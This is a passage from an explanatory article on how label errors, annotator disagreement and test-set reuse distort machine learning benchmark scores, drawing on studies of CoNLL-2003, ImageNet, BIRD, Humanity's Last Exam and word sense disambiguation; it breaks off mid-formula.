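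Model B is exactly as good as A, but it shares only 5 of its 15 reproduced wrong labels with A. B loses credit for the 10 that the reviewers corrected. It is also marked wrong on 10 items where its answer is right but the label is still wrong. With its 30 mistakes on sound items, B scores 95.0%, two points below A.

The CoNLL-2003 results give this objection some support. Favouritism may have inflated the gains, but it can't explain all of them. Rücker and Akbik's first round of checks used a tagger of the same type as FLERT, which Akbik had helped to develop. On the new labels, FLERT gained 3.0 points and Biaffine, which uses the same underlying language model, gained 3.2, while the older Flair gained only 1.4. But better models should gain more anyway, because more of their apparent errors are really label errors. FLERT also gained 1.3 points on the labels of Wang and colleagues, who had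 used no models to find errors. And the 2003 competition entries all lost points, even though Reiss and colleagues had used them to find errors.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. The estimates range from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for a set of quick drawings. The researchers used models to flag suspicious labels. For most of the sets, they then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each, along with the existing label and the model's best alternative. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flags.

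Correcting the labels in the ImageNet photograph test hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images that the workers had agreed to relabel, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the old labels and 29th by the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the patterns in label errors more closely. They calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of these mislabeled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

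The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of it is to be expected, because a model can't match both the old and the new label of the same image. The relabelling may also have favoured ResNet-50, which flagged the errors and supplied the alternative labels, and models related to it. That would explain why ResNet-18 came first and ResNet-50 second on the corrected images. The 9% figure also assumes that additional label errors would resemble those already found.

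To find wrong labels the models missed, reviewers check a control sample of randomly chosen unflagged items along with the flagged ones, under the same rules. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from almost every class. The experts found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because most images were unflagged, the estimated error rate rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

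Many of the images in that 20% show several objects, and their existing label is incomplete but not clearly wrong. The experts would have replaced the label with the suggested alternative for only 3.2% of the unflagged images. Together with the flagged images, these make up about 5% of ImageNet.

Rücker and Akbik had no such control. They measured the quality of their labels on 100 sentences drawn from those where at least two versions of the corpus disagreed. They found errors in only about 1% of the names, but this method can't find errors that all the versions share.

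Blind review guards against the reviewers' own preferences. Reviewers see the competing labels in random order, without knowing which is the original and which came from a model. Ideally, they also have no system of their own in the comparison. Rücker and Akbik did the annotation themselves and chose to see where each label came from, because this helped them spot inconsistencies. They also judged the final quality themselves, which they acknowledge was not ideal.

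### When a third of the labels are wrong

Error rates are much higher in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query in the database language SQL. The scorer runs the system's query and compares the result with that of the gold query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined BIRD, one of the main benchmarks. Experts corrected a random sample of 100 of the 1,534 questions in its development set, with help from an AI agent that flagged errors. Jin and Zhu tested 16 systems on both the original and corrected versions of the sample. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

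With only 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the new order is uncertain. But the small sample doesn't explain why the order changed. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample. A more serious problem is that the experts also rewrote unclear questions, so part of CHESS's gain may come from better questions rather than better labels.

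*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic audit in which four language models write their own queries for each question. A set of rules compares these with the gold query, and a statistical model combines the results. To calibrate the audit, the researchers drew 200 questions at random. Two PhD students checked each one independently, and professors settled disagreements. In the version of BIRD they checked, which differs slightly from the original release, 68 of the 200 gold answers were wrong. The BIRD team's November 2025 revision left 47 of those 68 unchanged.

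The random sample makes it possible to correct for the audit's own mistakes. On the revised version, the audit flagged 37.2% of all questions. In the sample, it caught 86% of the real errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound questions. The estimated error rate is therefore

(0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 0.37

with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. For Spider, an older benchmark, the estimate is 27%. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of a selection of 498 BIRD questions, and Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences between audits to their methods and definitions.

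Zhou and colleagues conclude that gaps below 5.09 points on BIRD's development set are not reliable, so the top system can't be separated from the next 20. Correcting one label can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions. If each of about 564 corrections changed the gap by two questions in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change would be 2 × √564 ≈ 47 questions, or 3.1 points, and 1.645 times that is 5.09. This is a worst case for random errors, because many corrections affect both systems in the same way. But the calculation assumes that corrections don't favour either system, and CHESS's 19-point gain suggests that they sometimes do.

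BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which protects against tuning to known answers but not against errors that the hidden set shares with the development set. Developers would choose the systems that best reproduce these errors on the development set, and those systems would then score higher on the hidden set too.

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the rankings of 30 systems on the two sets. The rank correlation was 0.664, whereas their noise model predicted 0.41. They say the difference is consistent with shared errors, but that their model may overstate the noise. The evidence is weaker still because they computed the prediction by taking the observed agreement and discounting each pair of systems with similar development scores. When two rankings mostly agree, this almost always gives a lower number than the observed one, even if the hidden labels are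 perfect. Shared errors are still plausible, since the odd labels for home teams in CoNLL-2003 appear in the training, development and test data.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Difficult questions are also difficult to label. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors built Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Few people can check its 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a perfect model would score only about 70% in those subjects.

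Such errors matter little while models fail most of the questions. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on the exam's text-only questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of independent test results. At this level, wrong answers in the key could make up a substantial part of a model's apparent mistakes. FutureHouse's estimate covers only two subjects, so it doesn't give a ceiling for the whole exam.

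HLE now has two cleaner versions. *HLE-Verified* is a checked and revised edition that keeps disputed questions in a separate set for experts to resolve. HLE-Diamond, from the exam's original makers, is a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Having fewer questions makes its scores less precise. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points on 1,000 questions, compared with less than 2 on 2,500.

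Scores on HLE-Diamond are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images from the original exam, but its HLE-Diamond tests include image questions. A higher score on the new set could therefore come from corrected answers, easier questions or a better model. To isolate the effect of the corrections, researchers would have to score one model's saved answers against both the old and new answer keys, using only questions that are the same in both sets.

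## What is the highest score a task allows?

Even with every wrong label corrected, a perfect score may be impossible because some items have no single right answer. In word sense disambiguation, a system chooses which dictionary meaning a word has in its context. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, give the example of a news story that quotes a scientist and adds "says Ray White". The dictionary has one sense of "say" for speaking aloud and another for stating an opinion, and the text doesn't show whether White spoke or wrote. A system can only guess which sense the annotators chose.

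Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the error that no system could avoid, and the task ceiling is 100% minus this error. Suppose that 70% of competent readers would choose one sense for an item and 30% another, and that the gold label is the choice of one reader picked at random. The best possible system always gives the more popular answer, so it is right 70% of the time on such items. If a tenth of the test items are like this and the rest are clear, the task ceiling is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%.

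Researchers rarely know these shares. They usually have only inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often two or more people give the same item the same label. Many have treated it as the highest score a system could reach, but systems can score well above it, and the real ceiling can also be below it.

### Measuring agreement

Two people who answer yes-or-no questions at random will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 items:

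| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 20 |
| A says no | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 items. A says yes to 60% of the items and B to 50%. If they answered at random at these rates, both would say yes 30% of the time and both would say no 20% of the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

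A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree. With three annotators, that share is 1 if all agree and 1/3 if only two do. Suppose three people give yes-or-no answers for ten items and all agree on six. The average share is then (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.733. If 60% of all their answers are yes, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and κ = (0.733 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.44.

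Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. If A and B each say yes to 95 of 100 items but never say no to the same one, they agree on 90 items. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. But tasks such as finding names have so many possible answers that chance agreement is close to zero, and kappa is then equivalent to F1.

*SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of annotated medical notes in Portuguese, gives the agreement thresholds common in computational linguistics, where 0.8 or more is good and 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable. It also warns that agreement is a poor predictor of how trained systems perform.

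### Is human agreement the ceiling?

The argument that human agreement sets a ceiling on scores goes back at least to the early 1990s. If people often disagree about the right answer, it is hard to say what it would mean for a program to be right more often than people agree. Kilgarriff (1999), in *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging*, explained that this worried researchers in word sense disambiguation because earlier studies had found agreement of only 68% and 57%, and a program limited to such scores would be useless in practice.

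A simple counterexample shows what is wrong with the argument. Three annotators answer yes-or-no questions that have definite right answers. Each is right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The organisers use the majority answer as the gold label. It is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

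0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

A perfect system would therefore score 97.2%, about 15 points above the agreement between annotators. With five annotators it would score 99.1%, although any two of them would still agree on only 82% of the items. If yes and no are equally common, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64, which is below the "tolerable" range even though the majority labels are very accurate.

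The best possible system can exceed human agreement even without voting. In the example where readers split 70 to 30, two random readers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while the best system matches a random reader 70% of the time. The sum of the squared shares never exceeds the largest share. So if annotators draw their answers independently from the same range of opinion, the best possible system agrees with an annotator at least as often as another annotator would.

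Agreement can also be higher than the ceiling. Suppose misleading guidelines cause all three annotators to give the same wrong label on 10% of items, and they label the rest correctly. They agree 100% of the time, but a system that answers every item correctly scores only 90% against their labels.

Kilgarriff avoided part of the problem in his own experiment by measuring the reliability of the whole labelling process instead of individual annotators. For Senseval, a competition in word sense disambiguation, two or three professional lexicographers labelled each item, and another settled their disagreements. New lexicographers then repeated the procedure for four words with 1,057 test items. The two sets of final labels matched 95.5% of the time, with partial credit where someone had chosen several senses. Kilgarriff concluded that the upper bound was around 95%, far above the 57% and 68%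 of the earlier studies. However, four words is a small sample, and the dictionary had unusually long entries with many examples.

### Systems that beat the annotators

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators limits how high a system can score. They found six papers that stated this belief explicitly, some by leading researchers, but none cited evidence for it. A professional search service couldn't find a source either. They also found six other papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. In those cases, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

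Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so the 20 systems they found show that a system can score above the agreement figure, but not how often this happens. They also argue that the results aren't noise, because agreement and system scores were strongly correlated (0.81) among these systems. The correlation adds little support, because they had selected systems that scored above the agreement figure, and this selection alone tends to make the two numbers rise together.

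Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show why a system can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item had a single numerical feature, and the higher its value, the more likely the two simulated annotators were to say yes. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on their labels averaged an F1 of 0.67 against the two annotators, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because the annotators' answers were partly random, whereas it had learned which answer was more likely and always gave that one.

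Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by varying how much the annotators' standards differed, how consistent the annotators were, and how much they relied on information the model didn't have. In 26 of 27 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The exception was when the annotators were very consistent, shared the same standard and relied heavily on the hidden information. When the model's own answers were also partly random, the count fell to 20 of 27. We can't infer much about real tasks from these counts, because the researchers chose how much information to hide. But it is plausible that a good model can exceed the agreement between annotators, unless it lacks important information.

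The belief may have persisted partly because the older models that most researchers knew were usually of the weaker kind, and partly because hard tasks tend to have both low agreement and low system scores. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes that agreement is approximately an upper bound, and reports three data sets on which the classifier's scores came close to it and three on which a gap remained. The same pattern would be expected if the classifiers had reached their own limits.

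The belief that scores can't exceed annotator agreement can lead researchers to replace a test too early. Richie and colleagues describe how, after systems reached that level on older word similarity tests, researchers concluded that the tests could no longer measure progress and paid for a new one. The old tests might still have separated better systems from worse ones.

A score above human agreement doesn't prove that a system is better than people. By 2016, programs that label words with their part of speech had been more than 97% accurate on the standard Wall Street Journal test for over a decade. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that people labeling 300 sentences from the same test agreed with each other less often than that, even after a review. They labeled the sentences from scratch, so a program's suggestions couldn't influence them. The programs may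 have learned the original annotators' conventions better than new annotators could.

### Careless annotators and ambiguous items

The ceiling depends on why annotators disagree. In the counterexample with three annotators, every question had a right answer and the mistakes were random, so voting removed most of them. But if 80% of the questions are clear and the other 20% are so ambiguous that people choose between two answers at random, any two annotators agree on 90% of the questions on average. No system's expected score can then exceed 90%, however many annotators vote, so the ceiling happens to equal the agreement rate.

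Asking the same person the same question twice can help distinguish the two cases. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring this intra-annotator agreement as well as agreement between annotators. An annotator who often contradicts their own earlier answers is careless or unsure. Two annotators who each answer consistently but disagree with each other probably understand the question differently. Medical researchers often report such repeat measurements, but language processing researchers extremely rarely do.

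If people consistently interpret an item differently, a single gold label may be the wrong target. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises the usual practice of treating all variation as noise, because this practice assumes that one true answer exists.

The highest possible score also depends on the scoring rule. The same agreement figure can allow very different scores, because annotators may agree on the most important items and differ on the rest, or the reverse. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) therefore proposes simulating annotators from the existing labels and scoring them with the benchmark's own measure.

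### The plateau in word sense disambiguation

Word sense disambiguation shows how wrong labels, ambiguous items and weak systems can hold scores down together. Systems choose the sense of each word from WordNet, an electronic dictionary with very fine distinctions between senses. Most have learned from SemCor, a set of texts in which annotators marked the senses of about 226,000 words. Since 2017, the standard test has been a collection of 7,253 items from five older competitions. For years, the best published scores on it stayed between about 79% and 83%.

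This looked like human level because researchers often gave 80%, the highest recorded agreement between annotators, as human performance. But Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, examined 541 items that seven leading systems had all got wrong and found mistakes that no person would make. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind", one of the best systems took "wind" to mean moving air.

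On these 541 items, each system chose WordNet's first-listed sense, usually the most common one, more than 60% of the time. That sense was correct for only 2% of the items. Some of this imbalance comes from selecting items that every system missed, but the systems also chose the first sense too often on the test as a whole.

Maru and colleagues also had an expert linguist check the labels. The corrected version has 4,917 items and leaves out one of the five older test sets, as well as words with only one sense.

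### The same answers, three sets of labels

Philippov and colleagues made a third set of labels by having three lexicographers independently review 363 suspicious items from the 2022 version without seeing the existing labels. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the new label. The team removed an item if all three disagreed or if at least two found it impossible to answer. The review changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items, which left 4,861 in the test.

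The team then scored each system's saved answers against all three sets of labels, using only the 4,861 remaining items. The language models' answers date from June and July 2026:

| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
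| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| ESCHER | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Always the first sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

(A safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 297 items, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead.)

GPT-5.5's score rose 10.2 points when the labels were corrected, although its answers stayed the same. SANDWiCH, a specialised system from 2025, scored highest on the 2017 labels but was more than ten points behind GPT-5.5 on the 2026 labels. SANDWiCH's score fell with each correction, so its answers must have matched more of the replaced labels than of the new ones, probably because it had learned some of the earlier annotators' habits.

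The three leading models come from different companies, and their scores are almost tied. In a paired bootstrap, GPT-5.5's lead of 0.4 points over Claude Fable 5 was not significant. Its lead of 0.7 points over Gemini was significant before correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.03), but not after.

The models had an easier task than someone reading a text with no dictionary, because they chose from a list of possible senses. They never had to think of a meaning themselves or notice that the right one was missing. WordNet also lists common senses first, so the order could have helped the models guess. But when the researchers shuffled the senses for five models, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average.

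A bigger concern is that GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels the lexicographers reviewed. An item went to review only if at least six of eight variants of the model voted against its 2022 label. The corrections could therefore hardly lower GPT-5.5's score, and it gained 190 items from them and lost 5.

Claude Fable 5 is a useful check because it came out after the selection. It gained 177 items and lost 17, a net gain of 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Gemini, which also had no part in the selection, gained 2.8. Favouritism may therefore explain GPT-5.5's small lead, but not most of the improvement. The check isn't fully independent, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

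Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gains. The older labels were public, so the models may have been trained on them, but a model that had memorised them would have lost points when the labels changed.

### Where experts disagree

The three lexicographers all made the same choice on only 35.5% of the 363 items. On average, any two of them agreed 54% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.537. Kappa is close to raw agreement because the large number of possible senses makes chance agreement nearly zero.

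These figures describe a selection of disputed items that makes up about 7% of the test, so they don't show how well experts would agree on the rest. The selection also distorts the models' scores. Items were reviewed because GPT-5.5 disputed their labels, so when the reviewers upheld a label, the model was usually wrong. On the 307 reviewed items that remained in the test, GPT-5.5 scored 66.1%, Gemini 64.8% and Claude 68.1%, which seems very low. GPT-5.5 was right on at least 190 of the 211 items whose labels changed, so it can have been right on at most about 13 of the 96 whose labels the reviewers confirmed.

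Many of the experts' disagreements were about very fine distinctions. Philippov and colleagues therefore grouped similar senses and rescored the same answers. All three lexicographers now agreed on 63.1% of the items, and kappa rose to 0.740. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 87.0% on the reviewed items and from 95.6% to 98.7% on the whole test.

Some increase is inevitable, because merging senses can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. The team measured this effect by randomly merging senses into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, 1,000 times. Random groups raised the models' accuracy on the reviewed items by 9 to 10 points on average, compared with 19 to 22 points for the real groups. So random merging accounts for almost half of the increase, and the rest comes from merging senses that people and models confuse.

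Five of the seven authors also have a commercial interest in this result, because they work for Glite, a company that is building a dictionary for language learners and uses these groups as its units of teaching. One of the three lexicographers is also a co-author, though no reviewer could change a label alone. To check the groups, the team repeated the analysis with three public sets of coarse senses. Average accuracy on the reviewed items rose to between 78% and 81%, which is lower than with Glite's groups but far above 66%. Kappa rose to between 0.575 and 0.683.

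Philippov and colleagues conclude that the best models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but only on coarse senses. On the 307 items, the average kappa for Glite's groups was 0.81 both between a model and a lexicographer and between two lexicographers. For the original fine senses, it was 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer and 0.60 between two lexicographers, a significant difference. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because an item stayed in the test only if at least two lexicographers had agreed on it. Before the team removed the other items, kappa between the lexicographers was 0.54.

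### Better labels for training

Correcting the test labels helped the older systems much less than the new language models. ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM gained only 3 to 4 points between the 2017 and 2026 labels. Philippov and colleagues suspected that errors in the training data were holding them back. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, which changed 21% of its labels, and retrained the three systems without altering anything else:

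| System | 2017 test labels, before → after | 2022 test labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

(ConSeC trained on SemCor alone here, whereas its scores in the earlier table come from a version with extra training data.)

GPT-5.5 wasn't used to make either set of test labels, so the systems can't have improved just by learning to imitate it. Each result comes from a single training run, but all three systems improved, and they also improved when Gemma 4 31B did the relabelling instead.

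The gains came entirely from items where the right answer wasn't WordNet's first sense. Accuracy on those items rose by 12 to 18 points, while accuracy on the others fell by up to 3 points. Training on the old labels had apparently made the systems choose the first sense too often, the same weakness Maru and colleagues had found.

The improvement on labels made by people shows that the new labels were better for training overall. It doesn't show that 21% of SemCor's labels were wrong, because no lexicographer checked the changes, and in some cases the old and new labels may be equally defensible.

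Outdated system design also held scores back. The team's modern version of BEM scored 80.8% on the 2017 test labels when trained on the original SemCor, 3.2 points more than BEM itself. With the relabelled data it reached 83.6%. The newer design and the better labels therefore each added about 3 points.

### Noise, ambiguity and model errors

The plateau between 79% and 83% was mainly a limit of the systems. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 10.2 points higher on the 2026 labels than on the 2017 labels, so at least a tenth of the items must have changed label. If the 2026 labels are right, a perfect system would have scored at most about 90% on the 2017 labels. ConSeC was 8 points below this noise ceiling. Label noise did lower these systems' scores, but much of the loss came from the training data.

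Most of GPT-5.5's shortfall came from the test labels. It was 14.6 points short of a perfect score on the 2017 labels, and corrections removed 10.2 of those points. One of its apparent mistakes was in a sentence about oil companies and "auctioned fields". The 2022 label gave "fields" the farmland sense, but all three lexicographers and the three leading models chose the sense for an area with something valuable underground.

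About 214 apparent errors remain on the 2026 labels, or 4.4% of the items. Some of these are unavoidable. On 183 of the reviewed items, three lexicographers chose the label by a vote of two to one. If experts in general would also split two to one on each of these items, the panel's majority would have chosen the less popular sense about a third of the time. Even an ideal system would then be marked wrong on about 61 items and lose 1.3 points, which puts the task ceiling near 98.7%. The ceiling would be lower if the unreviewed items also include ambiguous ones, as they probably do.

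Models also make mistakes where experts agree on the answer. In one sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", all three lexicographers chose the sense for the activity of negotiating, while all three leading models chose the sense for a discussion. Grouping similar senses removes this mistake from the count, so ambiguity can't explain all of the rise from 95.6% to 98.7% on coarse senses.

About 110 of GPT-5.5's apparent errors are on the 4,554 items that nobody reviewed. At least three of its eight variants had accepted the label on each of these items, which suggests that many of the errors are real mistakes or close calls. But some of the unreviewed labels are probably wrong. For 51 items, at least four of the five other models that had no part in the selection agreed on an answer different from the label. If they are right about all of those, 1.1% of the unreviewed labels are wrong,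 enough to change the order of the top three. The true share could be higher, because models can make the same mistakes as the annotators. Lexicographers would have to review a random sample of these items to measure it, which Philippov and colleagues say they intend to arrange.

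## Has the field overfitted the test set?

Researchers have scored thousands of systems on a few popular test sets, so some of the apparent progress may come from fitting those items. On older benchmarks in image recognition and named entity recognition, systems often score lower on newly collected items, but repeated use of the old test set seems to explain little of the drop. Language models are harder to check because their training data may include the test.

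Adaptive overfitting is test-set overfitting that arises when people choose and adjust systems according to their test scores. It can happen even if nobody trains a system on the test items.

### How scores reveal hidden labels

Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. A team submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees each list's score. About half of the lists score above 50%, and these average about 51.8%. The team then answers each question by a majority vote among those lists. This combined submission would score about 60%, although the team hasn't read any of the questions, and it would still be right only half the time on new ones.

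In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this attack on a Kaggle-style competition. They used 4,000 hidden labels for the public leaderboard and kept another 8,000 as a check. The attack pushed the public score well above chance, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

Honest researchers can overfit a test set without meaning to, though less efficiently than someone doing it deliberately. A team changes its system, looks at the test score and keeps the change if the score went up. Other teams read about the change and build on it. Some of these changes help only on that particular set of items, and these chance gains can accumulate. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the usual statistical guarantee no longer applies once a team modifies its model in response to a test score.

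### How many systems can one test set judge?

The guarantee does hold for systems that researchers fix before seeing any scores. For a single system, the chance that its score on n items is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With k systems, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

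ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 95% confidence, all k scores are within ε of the systems' true accuracies. In percentage points:

| Systems | 500 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.1 | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |
| 1,000 | ±10.3 | ±3.3 | ±1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | ±13.2 | ±4.2 | ±1.3 |

The number of systems has little effect on the margin, because only its logarithm enters the formula. The formula is also cautious, since it covers systems of any accuracy. With 50,000 items, it allows about 550 systems before the margin exceeds one point. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did a more exact calculation for models with a true accuracy of 75.6% on ImageNet, whose standard test has 50,000 photographs. Their limit was 257,397 models.

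Neither calculation covers systems that teams design using earlier scores. In the random-guessing example, the team fixed the first 100 lists in advance, and the luckiest would typically score about 56%. The 101st submission scored about 60% because it combined information from all the earlier scores. In the worst case, the error from these adaptive choices grows in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 1,000 systems to a million raises the margin for fixed systems by less than a third but multiplies √(k/n) by about 32.

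### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, for example one percentage point, and start without a best score.
2. When a team submits a system, calculate its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than the step, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
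4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose a team's best published error rate is 10%. If its next system has an error rate of 9.4%, the team sees 10% again and can't tell whether the change helped. If the rate is 8.7%, the team sees 9%. With steps of one point, the published rate can improve at most about 100 times, so a team learns almost nothing from most submissions. The random-guess attack fails because the team can no longer tell which lists of guesses were slightly better than average.

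With the Ladder, the worst-case error of the best published score grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n instead of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. This guarantee is still loose. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 items, the cube root is about 5 points, before any constants. But the guarantee hardly gets worse as submissions increase. The tradeoff is that teams get accurate feedback only when a submission sets a new best.

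A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay suggests that the Ladder does no harm but is not evidence that the competition needed it.

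The protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. Researchers who look only at whether a new system clearly beats the record learn very little about the hidden labels. Real research is less disciplined, because papers also report small gains and compare many variants on the test set.

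### New photographs for old benchmarks

The most direct check is to collect new test items the same way as the old ones and run the existing systems on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* for a popular set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They drew about 2,000 new images from the same source, matched the mix of search keywords, and had two of the authors repeat the original selection procedure. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

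All 30 classifiers scored lower on the new images, most of them by 4 to 10 points. A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added more classifiers and built a new ImageNet test with 10,000 photographs. Here are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
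| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

On ImageNet, the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the classifiers' ranking hardly changed on either benchmark, apart from some swaps between systems with nearly equal scores.

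A drop like this can occur because the new sample is harder by chance, the new images differ in kind from the old ones, or adaptive overfitting made the old scores too high. Chance can't explain it, since the margin of error on the new tests is only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared gains on the old and new tests. If later classifiers had mainly fitted the old images, each point gained on the old test should have come with less than a point on the new one. Instead, each point came with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet.

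This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but a slope above 1 is less impressive than it sounds because ResNet-110 made many more mistakes on the new CIFAR-10 images, which left a better classifier more mistakes to remove. Shake-Shake made 55% fewer errors than ResNet-110 on the old images and 53% fewer on the new ones. By that measure, its advantage was slightly smaller on the new images.

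Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would miss overfitting that inflated all the old scores by the same amount.

### Why scores fell but the order held

The leading explanation is that the new images were harder. For the ImageNet replication, at least ten crowd workers looked at each candidate photograph and selected it if it showed the right object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. They checked all three by hand and removed wrong labels.

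| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change from the old score (points) |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of images alone therefore moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as the spread among nearly all the neural networks in the study. The main replication used the hardest set because its selection rate was closest to the original images' 71%. By this measure it should have been about as difficult as the original set, so something else must have made it harder. Noise in the selection rates may be the cause. If the new candidates were worse on average than the original images, some mediocre ones would have matched the originals' rate only because the workers who judged them happened to be generous.

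Recht and colleagues use a simple model to show how harder items can lower every score without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

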